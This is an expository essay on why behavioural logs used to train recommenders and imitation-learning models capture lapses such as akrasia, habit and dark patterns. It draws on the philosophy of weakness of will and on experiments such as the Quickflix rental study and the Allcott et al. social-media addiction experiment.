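# When training data records what people did rather than what they meant to do

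## What a behavioural log records

A behavioural log records what people did with a piece of software and in what context, such as which videos they watched and for how long, what they clicked or bought, and which keys they pressed. Companies train two broad families of machine-learning model on these logs: recommender systems and imitation-trained models. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes recommender systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on large platforms. These systems learn from the logs what to show next, while imitation-trained models learn how to carry out a task the way a person would.

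People do not always do what they meant to do, a difference psychologists call the intention-behaviour gap. Some actions in a log are lapses, meaning that they depart from what the person intended or judged best and that the person would not endorse them on reflection. Philosophers disagree about exactly which actions count as lapses. The log does not mark them, so a model trained on the log learns from the lapses along with everything else.

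Suppose someone opens a video app a little after nine in the evening to read one message from a friend. The message takes 25 seconds. A video starts playing on the next screen, and the person closes the app forty minutes after opening it. The log of the session might look like this:

| Time | Event | Item | Length (s) | Viewed (s) | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | app opened | | | | |
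| 21:04:13 | message opened | text from a contact | | 25 | |
| 21:04:38 | video started | bread-making | 31 | 31 | no |
| 21:05:09 | video started | football clip | 48 | 6 | no |
| 21:05:15 | video started | dog on a skateboard | 62 | 124 | yes |
| … | 68 more videos | | | | |
| 21:43:57 | video started | kitchen gadget | 40 | 13 | no |
| 21:44:10 | app closed | | | | |

Real logs have more columns of much the same type. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app whose users spent about 128 minutes a day on it. The dataset covers 27,285 people and some 322 million ordinary recommendations, or nearly 12,000 per person. Each row has a timestamp and twelve feedback signals, including click, like, "hate" and view time. On one of the app's screens, people choose a video by tapping its thumbnail, and the click is the main sign of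 interest. On the most commonly used screen, the next video plays without a click, so view time is used as the sign of satisfaction. The satisfaction of the person with the message is therefore measured by how long they took to leave.

The table does not show that the person came for the message, had planned to be in bed by half past nine, thought about stopping at 21:25, or was annoyed with themselves at 21:44. Someone who had looked forward all day to forty minutes of silly videos and glanced at a message first would leave exactly the same rows. The order of events might offer a hint, since sessions that begin with a message could be unplanned more often than others. But a model would need data from outside the log on which sessions people had planned to learn that.

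### How the rows become training signal

A recommender typically learns to predict engagement, meaning measured interaction with content such as clicks, replies and time spent, and then ranks by the prediction. The social network X has made its version public. In the notes to the code for its For You feed, X (2026) describes a model that reads a user's engagement history and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying, sharing, dwelling on the post, pressing "not interested" and blocking the author. The score is a weighted sum:

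$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Positive actions have positive weights and complaints have negative ones. After further adjustments, such as limiting repeated posts by the same author, the feed shows the highest-ranked posts.

X released the weights too, in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. By then the model was making about sixty predictions per post. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. By these weights alone, 125 predicted seconds of viewing count as much as a like predicted with certainty, although the real ratio depends on how the model scales its outputs. X often changes the weights. By December a like stood at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who goes through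 each release.

So the formula does give displeasure a heavy weight, but only when users act on it, and each of those actions applies to a single post. The person in the example had nothing against the dog on the skateboard. If they objected to anything, it was to spending forty minutes on the feed, and none of X's fifteen actions records that.

Imitation learning uses the same rows differently. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the action a person took in each situation. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and an action *a*, and training looks for the policy π (a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation) under which the recorded actions are most probable:

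$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The robotics paper *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes that maximising the average log-probability a model gives to the recorded actions is equivalent to matching its distribution of actions to the demonstrator's as closely as possible. The mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π_person(*a*|*s*) minus log π(*a*|*s*). The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of log π(*a*|*s*).

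Suppose that on 100 evenings a person has just read a message and a video is playing. They stay on 70 of those evenings and leave on the other 30. If *p* is the model's probability of staying, training maximises 70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 0.7. The person may have meant to leave on all 100 evenings, but the result would be the same because the expression doesn't include their intention.

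In April 2026 Meta began logging its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, under its Model Capability Initiative, so that AI agents could learn to do everyday computer work. The company said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Those examples presumably include people opening the wrong menu or getting distracted by a news site. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta suspended the programme in September after staff protests and an internal leak of the data. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026).

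### The assumption underneath

Both methods can predict behaviour accurately. If the person would watch for another forty minutes tomorrow, a model that predicts this is right. The problem arises when somebody uses the prediction to decide what people should get. Ranking a feed by predicted engagement makes sense as a service to users only if engaging with something shows that they wanted it. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, and one that a person reports when asked a stated preference. A feed ranked by engagement is designed to serve revealed preferences rather than stated ones.

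Behavioural cloning relies on a closely related assumption. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally and the demonstration shows the correct action. Practitioners know that this is often false. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that demonstrations may contain errors, and recommends running the trained system through whole tasks rather than relying on how well it predicts recorded actions. That works when the task has a visible goal, such as putting a cup on a shelf, but it is much less clear what the equivalent check would be for an evening on a video app.

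Developers still have good reasons to prefer behavioural data. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) grant that such data are plentiful, require no effort from users and predict future behaviour very well, though they think the field relies on them too heavily. They also cite Xavier Amatriain's view, drawn from experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals beat explicit ratings "almost always". But behavioural data have a built-in advantage if the test is whether users respond to the recommendations, because that test also measures behaviour.

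A click can also mislead even when it is fully intended. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 people about services such as YouTube, Netflix and Amazon, and found that users change what they do to steer the recommender. Someone might search for old favourites to repair a profile that no longer reflects their tastes. A model that treats the resulting click as a simple wish for the item misinterprets it.

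### Five ways for an action to miss the intention

Actions that do depart from intentions depart from them for different reasons, and the differences matter for any attempt at a correction.

*Akratic lapse.* Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best. At 21:25 the person thinks "I should stop now" but watches the next video.

A familiar cue triggers a habitual action largely regardless of the person's present goals. For example, someone steps into a lift, takes out their phone and opens an app before thinking about whether they want anything from it.

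A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend. For example, a shop puts "Continue with free trial" on a large green button and the way to decline in small grey type underneath, so a customer in a hurry ends up with a subscription.

Someone buys a charger because they mistakenly believe it fits their laptop. The purchase is deliberate, and it is sensible given what they believe.

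*Accidental click.* The page shifts while it loads, and a thumb aimed at a headline lands on an advertisement.

One session can involve several of these. The forty minutes may have begun as habit, carried on through autoplay (which some would count as a dark pattern) and ended in akrasia. Detecting each would take a different kind of extra evidence. A minimum view time, for example, catches many accidental clicks, because people leave at once when they land somewhere by mistake, and it also catches some mistaken beliefs. But akratic sessions run long, so they pass the minimum, and a rule that favours longer viewing gives them more weight.

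### Why more data does not settle it

With enough records, it might seem, the slips should cancel out. Some do. Suppose a person would like, on reflection, to spend *v* minutes an evening on the app, and write the time recorded on evening *i* as

$$y_i = v + b + e_i$$

Here *e* is a random slip with an average of zero, and *b* is a systematic error, the amount by which the person overshoots on a typical evening. Averaging over *n* evenings shrinks the typical size of the random part in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged, so the average approaches *v* + *b*.

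Suppose *v* = 10 minutes, *b* = 20 minutes, and random slips have a standard deviation of 24 minutes. If the average after four evenings equals its expected value of 30 minutes, a range of two standard errors either side runs from 6 to 54 minutes. This range is wide, but it includes the 10 minutes the person wanted. After 400 evenings, the range around the same average is ten times narrower, from 27.6 to 32.4 minutes, and 10 minutes is far outside it.

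Some of the five sources can be either random or systematic. Accidental clicks are mostly harmless if they fall evenly on all items, because they then raise every item's count together and leave the ranking unchanged. They become systematic if one advertisement always sits where thumbs land. Mistaken beliefs average out when each person errs in a different way, but not when a misleading title fools everyone in the same direction. Akrasia, habit and dark patterns tend to be systematic, because the same temptation, cue or button repeatedly produces the same departure from what people intended. Experiments are needed to measure how large these departures are.

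Many methods for inferring goals from behaviour nevertheless treat every departure from those goals as random. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) make this point about inverse reinforcement learning in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or rewards that would explain what someone did, and a common version assumes that people choose optimally apart from random noise. Under that assumption, a smoker who is trying and failing to quit may appear to truly prefer smoking, and each further cigarette counts as further evidence of that preference.

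Better sampling of content doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender's log is biased because it mostly records reactions to items the recommender selected. To address this in KuaiRand, Gao and colleagues inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds nearly 1.2 million times over about two weeks. This corrects for which videos people had the chance to watch, but it doesn't show whether they were glad to have watched them, since a person who cannot put the phone down will sit through random videos too.

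### Early critics

Interface designers faced a small version of this problem in the 1960s. Warren Teitelman argued that computers should "do what I mean" by working out what a user intended by a faulty instruction and correcting it. Lyngs and colleagues recount that critics said his systems did what *Teitelman* meant, because the corrections reflected his idea of a sensible instruction. A wrong correction to a typing error is usually a minor nuisance, since users know what they were trying to type and can object immediately, but users of a recommender may not be sure what they intended.

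In 2016, Ekstrand and Willemsen extended the complaint about "behaviorism" to recommender research. They used the term to mean favouring clicks over ratings, testing systems by what users do instead of asking about their experience, and ignoring what users say they prefer when it conflicts with what they do. Among other examples, they cited a 2014 keynote in which Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that the company could not tell from its key metric, people watching films, whether someone was getting value from the service or was addicted to it.

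Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possible explanations when a user says one thing and does another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow the behaviour. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will entrench it. Both explanations fit the same log but require opposite responses. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted designers to keep using behavioural data but also to ask people about their goals, through something as simple as a "must read" flag for certain friends' posts.

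Asking users what they want has its own problems. Lyngs and colleagues described them two years later, mostly through a comic dialogue between executives at an imaginary technology company who are looking for a metric. One wants to keep engagement and occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another would ask people to look back over their past activities, and then minimise their regret. A third objects that regret is an imperfect guide, because someone who regrets one evening might have regretted the alternative just as much. In the introduction, they add that people's answers depend on a question's wording and timing, and that nobody has settled which moment shows what a person "really" wants.

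## When an action counts as a lapse: the philosophical arguments

Training a model to separate lapses from preferences first requires defining the difference. Philosophers have offered several definitions, which classify even ordinary cases differently, such as an evening spent on a video app.

One old position is that no action counts as a lapse. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a modern version in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his argument. Hare thought that judging "I ought to stop" involves commanding oneself to stop, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if they can. On his view, someone who carried on when they could have stopped never fully judged that they ought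 to stop.

If Hare is right, a record of free choices is also a record of what people judged best, which is close to the assumption behind revealed preference. He explained apparent exceptions by saying that the person either was unable to stop or meant "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, reporting what other people would say they should do. Both happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." He described a diner at a college high table who takes two portions of an ice-cream pudding cut to give each person one, without losing control of himself or snatching at the dish.

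### Judgement, resolution and desire

Under Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, a person acts akratically if they intentionally do one thing while believing that an alternative is open to them and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The person who thinks "I should stop now" at 21:25 and watches the next video meets all three conditions, so the definition counts this as a lapse.

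Davidson thought people sometimes intentionally act against their better judgement, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule this out. The first is that people who intentionally do one of two things they believe themselves free to do will do the one they want more. The second is that people who judge *a* better than *b* want *a* more. Together they imply that nobody intentionally does *b* while judging *a* better. Davidson resolved the conflict by distinguishing the judgement that *a* is better in light of everything one has considered from the judgement that *a* is better outright. The akratic person makes the first judgement without the second, as a detective might see that the evidence points to a suspect without yet concluding that the suspect did it. Davidson considered this irrational but possible.

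Most later philosophers think Davidson left something out. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to abstain but that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached an unconditional verdict against drinking, and Davidson's two principles don't allow him to drink intentionally despite it. The objection damages Davidson's explanation of akrasia more than his definition, since Sam still meets the definition's three conditions. Somebody labelling a log could therefore use the definition without settling how akrasia is possible.

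Richard Holton thinks that the traditional standard is wrong. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to and never will. His behaviour is odd, perhaps culpable, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would use the term for a man who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps succumbing to rare steak. Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to hold out against desires that the person expects to feel later. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one day of terrible thirst is not weak-willed, because it was reasonable to revise the resolution.

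The two accounts often agree, but they come apart in cases that are easy to imagine. Take the person with the video app, and four versions of what happens at half past nine:

| At half past nine | Akratic (Davidson)? | Weak-willed (Holton)? |
|---|---|---|
| They had resolved to stop, still think it best, and watch on | yes | yes |
| They had resolved to stop, decide that a few more videos are fine after all, and watch on | no | yes, if the change of mind is unreasonable |
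| They had made no resolution, think it best to stop, and watch on | yes | no |
| They had resolved to stop, learn that tomorrow's early meeting is off, and watch on | no | no |

The second row shows why asking people at the time can miss a lapse. Someone asked at half past nine "Do you want to keep watching?" would sincerely say yes. This may be common. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) discusses Holton's claim that temptation often shifts people's judgement, so that giving in seems right when they do it. The change of mind doesn't make the evening any better. Alison McIntyre has argued that people who give in while admitting that they shouldn't are typically more rational than people who persuade themselves that giving in is right. A definition that counted only the first group's actions as lapses would excuse the second group because they had persuaded themselves.

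In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire move one to act. According to the course notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, people have free will to the extent that their effective desires depend on their second-order volitions. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, contrasts him with a willing addict who has no more control over the habit, but whose drug-taking expresses who he is. Frankfurt also described a third figure, the "wanton", who has conflicting desires and no preference about which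 prevails.

All three addicts could have identical dose logs, yet only the unwilling addict is acting against himself. The wanton may be the most relevant to a video feed, because many people have presumably never formed a view on whether they want to be moved by the desire to watch a dog on a skateboard. If a survey asks them, they will probably give an answer anyway.

Joshua May and Richard Holton ran experiments on how people ordinarily use the term "weakness of will". In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, they concluded that neither Holton's earlier account nor Alfred Mele's rival one was quite right. They suggested that weakness of will is a cluster concept, which people apply based on several features, none of them decisive alone.

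### Does reflection deserve the last word?

Davidson, Holton and Frankfurt each compare the action with something more considered, whether a judgement, a resolution or a higher-order desire. One could go further and treat the considered state as what the person really wants. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) complain in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* that current recommenders track revealed preferences rather than "considered" ones, which they define as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

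But considered judgements can be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but doesn't. Jonathan Bennett and later McIntyre used the case to show that an akratic action can be wiser than the judgement it goes against. Huck based his judgement mainly on Miss Watson's supposed property rights and left out much else, including his friendship with Jim. Nomy Arpaly, who wrote that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief," gives the example of Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry whose talents do not suit the field. Emily periodically reconsiders her decision to pursue the degree and always concludes that she should persevere, but each time she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. If she quits one day on impulse, against her own judgement, she does what she has most reason to do.

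Defenders of the traditional view reply that, however well things turned out, Emily's reasoning was still defective because she ignored her own conclusion about what she had most reason to do. That may be a fair criticism of Emily, but it is little help to someone deciding what to recommend to her, who needs to know which option is better for her. On that question, Arpaly seems right that reflection has no automatic authority, though her argument doesn't give behaviour automatic authority either. Emily's feelings deserved weight because they responded over a long period to facts about her life, whereas a viewer may feel drawn to the next video at 21:25 mostly because it has already started playing.

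In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make a more radical objection. They criticize "preference purification", the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, and that there is no evidence for such an agent.

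One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than people who chose after lunch, even with the delivery time held constant. Time of day looks like a bad reason to choose differently, but the conflict between the two sets of choices does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about plans, because these workers were choosing calmly for a future date, much as someone does when filling a watchlist, and their state at the time still affected what they chose.

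The central argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe truly prefers. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other, so he may not be able to decide by reasoning alone. He still feels drawn to the more prominent item, and taking it breaks no rule of good reasoning. His choices can therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do. If a rational agent must have a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and there would be no reason to attribute it to Joe.

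Some choices still count as mistakes under this argument. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has probably made one, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. A customer who misreads a button and ends up with an unwanted subscription seems similar. The argument applies where no such ranking exists, as with much of what people watch. It also applies to the "considered preferences" of Lazar and colleagues, whose definition adds information and self-control to a person in much the same way.

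### Keeping choice as the standard

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a way to do without the inner agent. In *Beyond revealed preference*, they keep choice as the standard but draw conclusions only where choices are consistent. Roughly, a person "unambiguously" chooses *x* over *y*, written

$$x \, P^* \, y,$$

if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. The analyst separates the options themselves from the surrounding conditions, such as the display in the cafeteria. If the choice changes with those conditions, the method leaves the pair unranked.

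On its own, this leaves many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to discard "suspect" choices, which people made under conditions that impair their ability to attend to information, process it or carry out their decisions. Suppose that over 100 evenings a person chooses between stopping at half past nine and continuing to watch. Autoplay is on for 60 evenings, and they keep watching on 45 of them. It is off for the other 40, and they stop every time. The full record gives no ranking, because they have chosen both ways. If there is good evidence that autoplay impairs their ability to carry out a decision, the analyst drops the 60 evenings and uses the remaining 40 to rank stopping above continuing. A single contrary evening among the 40 would remove that ranking, so real logs, which contain many stray clicks, would need a statistical version of the rule.

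Bernheim and Rangel saw two problems with going by what a person chooses most often. There are many ways to count situations, and the situation in which the person decides well may be a rare one. A video app, for example, has far more records of tired evenings than of Sunday afternoons spent thinking about how to use one's evenings.

It is harder to decide which conditions count as misleading. Experiments could show that customers misread a deceptive button. Hunger is less clear, because it may distort a choice of snack or it may remind people how much they enjoy a Mars bar. Bernheim and Rangel note that people might judge their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate. Their method therefore doesn't favor the calm, distant choice by default, and declaring every late-night session suspect without evidence would reintroduce the assumption that reflective choices are authoritative.

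Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Robert Sugden's criticisms if economists rethink its normative foundations. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification itself by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to assumptions about how they reason. Sugden still holds that most normative behavioural economics relies on an inner rational agent. The two sides are closer on the narrower question of how to read a log. In the cafeteria, Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave cake and fruit unranked unless someone showed that one display impaired Joe's choice, and Infante and colleagues think there may be no ranking to find. On both views, a recommender that had to label every action as either a lapse or a true preference would be wrong.

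### Five marks of a lapse

These arguments suggest what evidence of a lapse to look for, though they don't give a company a test it could run. Five signs seem usable, but each misleads in some cases, which is a reason to look for several at once, as May and Holton's cluster concept would suggest.

*Rejection on reflection* is the most direct test. It counts an action as a lapse if the person, when calm and with the facts available, says they would rather have acted differently. It fails for Emily, who might well say the next morning that quitting was a mistake, and for anyone reciting other people's standards in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

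A test of *lasting regret* adds how people feel about an action over time, which researchers can measure by asking them after individual sessions. Holton says that abandoning a resolution brings a different kind of regret from passing up an option, sometimes mixed with shame or guilt. Someone who picks one good film over another may be wistful about the second without having lapsed. Regret is an imperfect test, though, since Huck feels bad after protecting Jim, and a person who has talked themselves into a few more videos may feel no regret at all.

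A person who buys an app that locks their phone at half past nine shows *willingness to pay for restraint*. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it costs money. It shows how much the person cares about a resolution, but not whether the resolution is sensible; even Holton's water-faster might pay a friend to lock the kitchen. Analysts can also infer restraint wrongly. Infante and colleagues doubt an economic model that explains students' cautious bets in laboratory experiments by assuming that the typical student deliberately keeps herself short of cash.

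*Dependence on a cue* suggests that an action is habitual, but not necessarily that it is a lapse. If someone opens an app in nearly every lift and hardly anywhere else, a wish to see videos is a poor explanation. A man who phones his mother whenever he passes her favourite bakery is also responding to a cue, but he may be entirely glad that he does. Joe's lunch depends on a cue too, and neither of his choices is a lapse.

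The last mark is *persistence when the outcome has lost its value*, which means that the person carries on after the reward has stopped being rewarding. Edmund Henden distinguishes addiction from giving in to temptation partly because people with addictions may keep taking drugs they no longer enjoy. The mark therefore helps identify habits and compulsions, but it misses ordinary akrasia, since Austin's diner presumably enjoyed his second portion. It also applies to the father who has lost interest in a series but watches the eighth season because his daughter wants to talk about it.

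The last two marks can be detected from behaviour if the log records enough context. Detecting the first three generally requires asking people or offering them something to buy. This extra evidence is hard to do without, because a formal proof shows that behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation of it is correct without further assumptions.

### The unwatched documentaries

A hypothetical viewer adds a documentary to her watchlist most Sundays. After a year the list has forty titles, and she has watched two of them. On weekday evenings she watches comedies, laughs, and goes to bed at a reasonable hour. She says in a survey that she should watch more documentaries.

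Her answer looks like rejection on reflection, but it is weak evidence, because she may only be describing what well-informed people watch. It would be better to ask whether she wishes she had watched the glacier documentary last Tuesday. Suppose she says no, feels no regret in the morning, and still finds the comedies funny. The app offers a setting that hides comedies on weekdays, and she leaves it off, so she won't accept restraint even when it is free. Comedies do fill the top row of her screen, and she might watch a few more documentaries if they were there instead, but that makes her like Joe in the cafeteria.

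On this evidence she isn't lapsing. Adding a title to a list is not a resolution in Holton's sense, because she never meant it to withstand a desire for comedy. She would like to be someone who craves documentaries, which Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, but she has no second-order volition because she doesn't want that craving to decide what she watches tonight. She holds the aspiration loosely, if at all. The list could still be useful to her at another time, but it is no reason to take away her comedies.

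Her comedies would instead count as lapses by Holton's standard if she had enrolled in a climate course, resolved to watch one documentary a week for it, turned on the setting that hides comedies, switched it off again at nine each evening, and felt annoyed with herself at breakfast. They would also be lapses by Davidson's standard if she still thought the documentary was the better choice when she pressed play. Her watchlist and viewing history could be the same in both versions, and only the record of the setting would differ.

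## Experiments on temptation, habit and deceptive design

Only data on real people can show how many are like the climate student, who switches off her own restriction every night, and how many are like the contented comedy-watcher. The most useful studies either recorded people's choices twice, once in advance and once on the spot, or randomly varied one possible cause and measured the effect.

### How closely behaviour follows intention

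The simplest approach is to ask people what they intend, wait, and see what they do. Across many such studies, the correlation between intention and behaviour averages 0.53, according to McDermott (2016), who cites a 2002 review by Paschal Sheeran. Differences in intention therefore account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the differences in behaviour. Even this figure may overstate the effect of intentions, because someone who has jogged every morning for years will both intend to jog tomorrow and do it, whether or not the intention contributes anything.

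Thomas Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis pooled 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group, then compared its behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group but exceeded only about 64% in behaviour. A later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which covered only physical activity, found an even weaker effect. The review *The Intention-Behavior Gap* adds that statistical simulations suggest changing people's intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

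Weakness of will explains only part of this shortfall. People also forget, fall ill or find the gym closed, and a persuasive leaflet may change their questionnaire answers more than their plans. Many of the intentions psychologists study are to do something, such as exercise. A log has no row for a run that somebody planned but didn't go on, so a model trained on the log gets no information about that intention. The lapses that do leave rows are mostly things people did without planning to, and we can't infer much from the general figures about how common those are.

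### Films for later and films for tonight

The records of a DVD rental company come unusually close to showing both what people planned to watch and what they watched. In 2006, customers on the most popular plan at Quickflix, an Australian firm, paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. They listed the films they wanted next in an ordered queue. They were choosing for some future evening when they added a film to the queue, but for that same night when they picked one of the discs at home.

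Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed four months of film rental records, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. They expected people to favour easy pleasures more when a choice took effect at once. They therefore predicted that customers would keep worthy films longer and more often return them after films they had rented later.

The researchers measured worthiness using ratings from 145 American volunteers, who had scored films both as "shoulds", with mostly long-term benefits, and as "wants", with mostly short-term ones. For the 500 rated films that Quickflix stocked, they worked out how the difference between the two scores depended on genre, age rating and other features. They then used the result to score all 17,258 titles in the catalogue. The highest score went to *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, and the lowest to *The Story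 of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film. The features explained only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, so the score of any single film is rough.

Customers kept worthier films slightly longer, with the same customer holding a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation further towards "should". At the extremes, the model predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. To study the order of viewing, the researchers examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other and had out at the same time. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the worthier of the two, compared with 11.3% when it was the less worthy. The true difference may be larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and so could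 not choose which to watch first.

Keeping a serious film until the right mood comes along could be sensible. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the extra time customers held serious films was more than a third smaller among those who had rented one standard deviation more films. They reason that people would not abandon a sensible practice as they learned. But experienced customers may have become better at predicting their moods and ordered serious films closer to the time they wanted them. The researchers also surveyed 121 people who had rented a serious ("should") film before another film but returned it after the other one. Of these, 64.5% said the other film had been more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they had been saving the serious one for the right mood. Even the first answer doesn't establish a lapse, since someone content with choosing a comedy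 would say the same.

Quickflix stored customers' queues as well as their returns, so the effect of temptation is visible in this log, but only in averages. If an analyst flags every pair of films in which a customer rented the worthier one first and returned it second, the excess over pairs in the other order is 2 points out of 13.3. That is about one flagged pair in seven, and the analyst can't tell from the log which pairs those are. A streaming service with a watchlist could make the same comparison, but a feed that plays the next video automatically has no earlier choice to compare with.

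### Separating temptation from habit

People may use social media more than they planned because each session is tempting, because past use has made the next session more attractive, or both. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, designed an experiment to measure the two effects separately. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, through advertisements that did not mention phones or social media, and analysed data from 1,933. Each participant installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

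For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of the apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. Their use stayed 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that habit affects how much people use the apps.

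Independently, the researchers gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Most people could get more time by pressing "snooze", usually after a delay, but some could not extend a limit at all. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the last weeks of the study. Access to the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, and this willingness to pay for restraint helps identify a lapse.

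To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model. When planning, a person values *x* minutes of use in the ordinary way. When the time comes, the person chooses as if those minutes brought an extra benefit γ*x*, where γ is the strength of temptation. Past use meanwhile builds up a stock of habit *s*, which makes current use more attractive:

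$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the habit carries over to the next period. Temptation therefore raises use both directly and through the habit that the extra use creates.

A simplified version shows the size of the second effect. Suppose that removing temptation cuts use by *d* minutes straight away, and that each minute cut eventually removes another *k* minutes by weakening the habit. The total reduction is

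$$d + kd + k^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-k}$$

With *d* = 22 and *k* = 0.54, this comes to 48 minutes. In the full model, self-control problems also account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The simplification assumes that people ignore how today's use will affect tomorrow's, and the experiment suggests that they nearly do. Participants knew about the bonus three weeks ahead and could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early, but they made only about 12% of the early reduction that the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account.

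The experiment measured the 22 minutes directly, while the 48 also depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how habits fade. The researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely, and the estimate would be higher if some remained. It also rises when the sample is reweighted to resemble the American population. But surveys guided participants through setting their limits, and a limit buried in a settings menu would probably do less. About half of the time people saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone.

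People differ widely around this average. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Subtracting 31% from everyone's viewing time would therefore overcorrect for some people and undercorrect for others.

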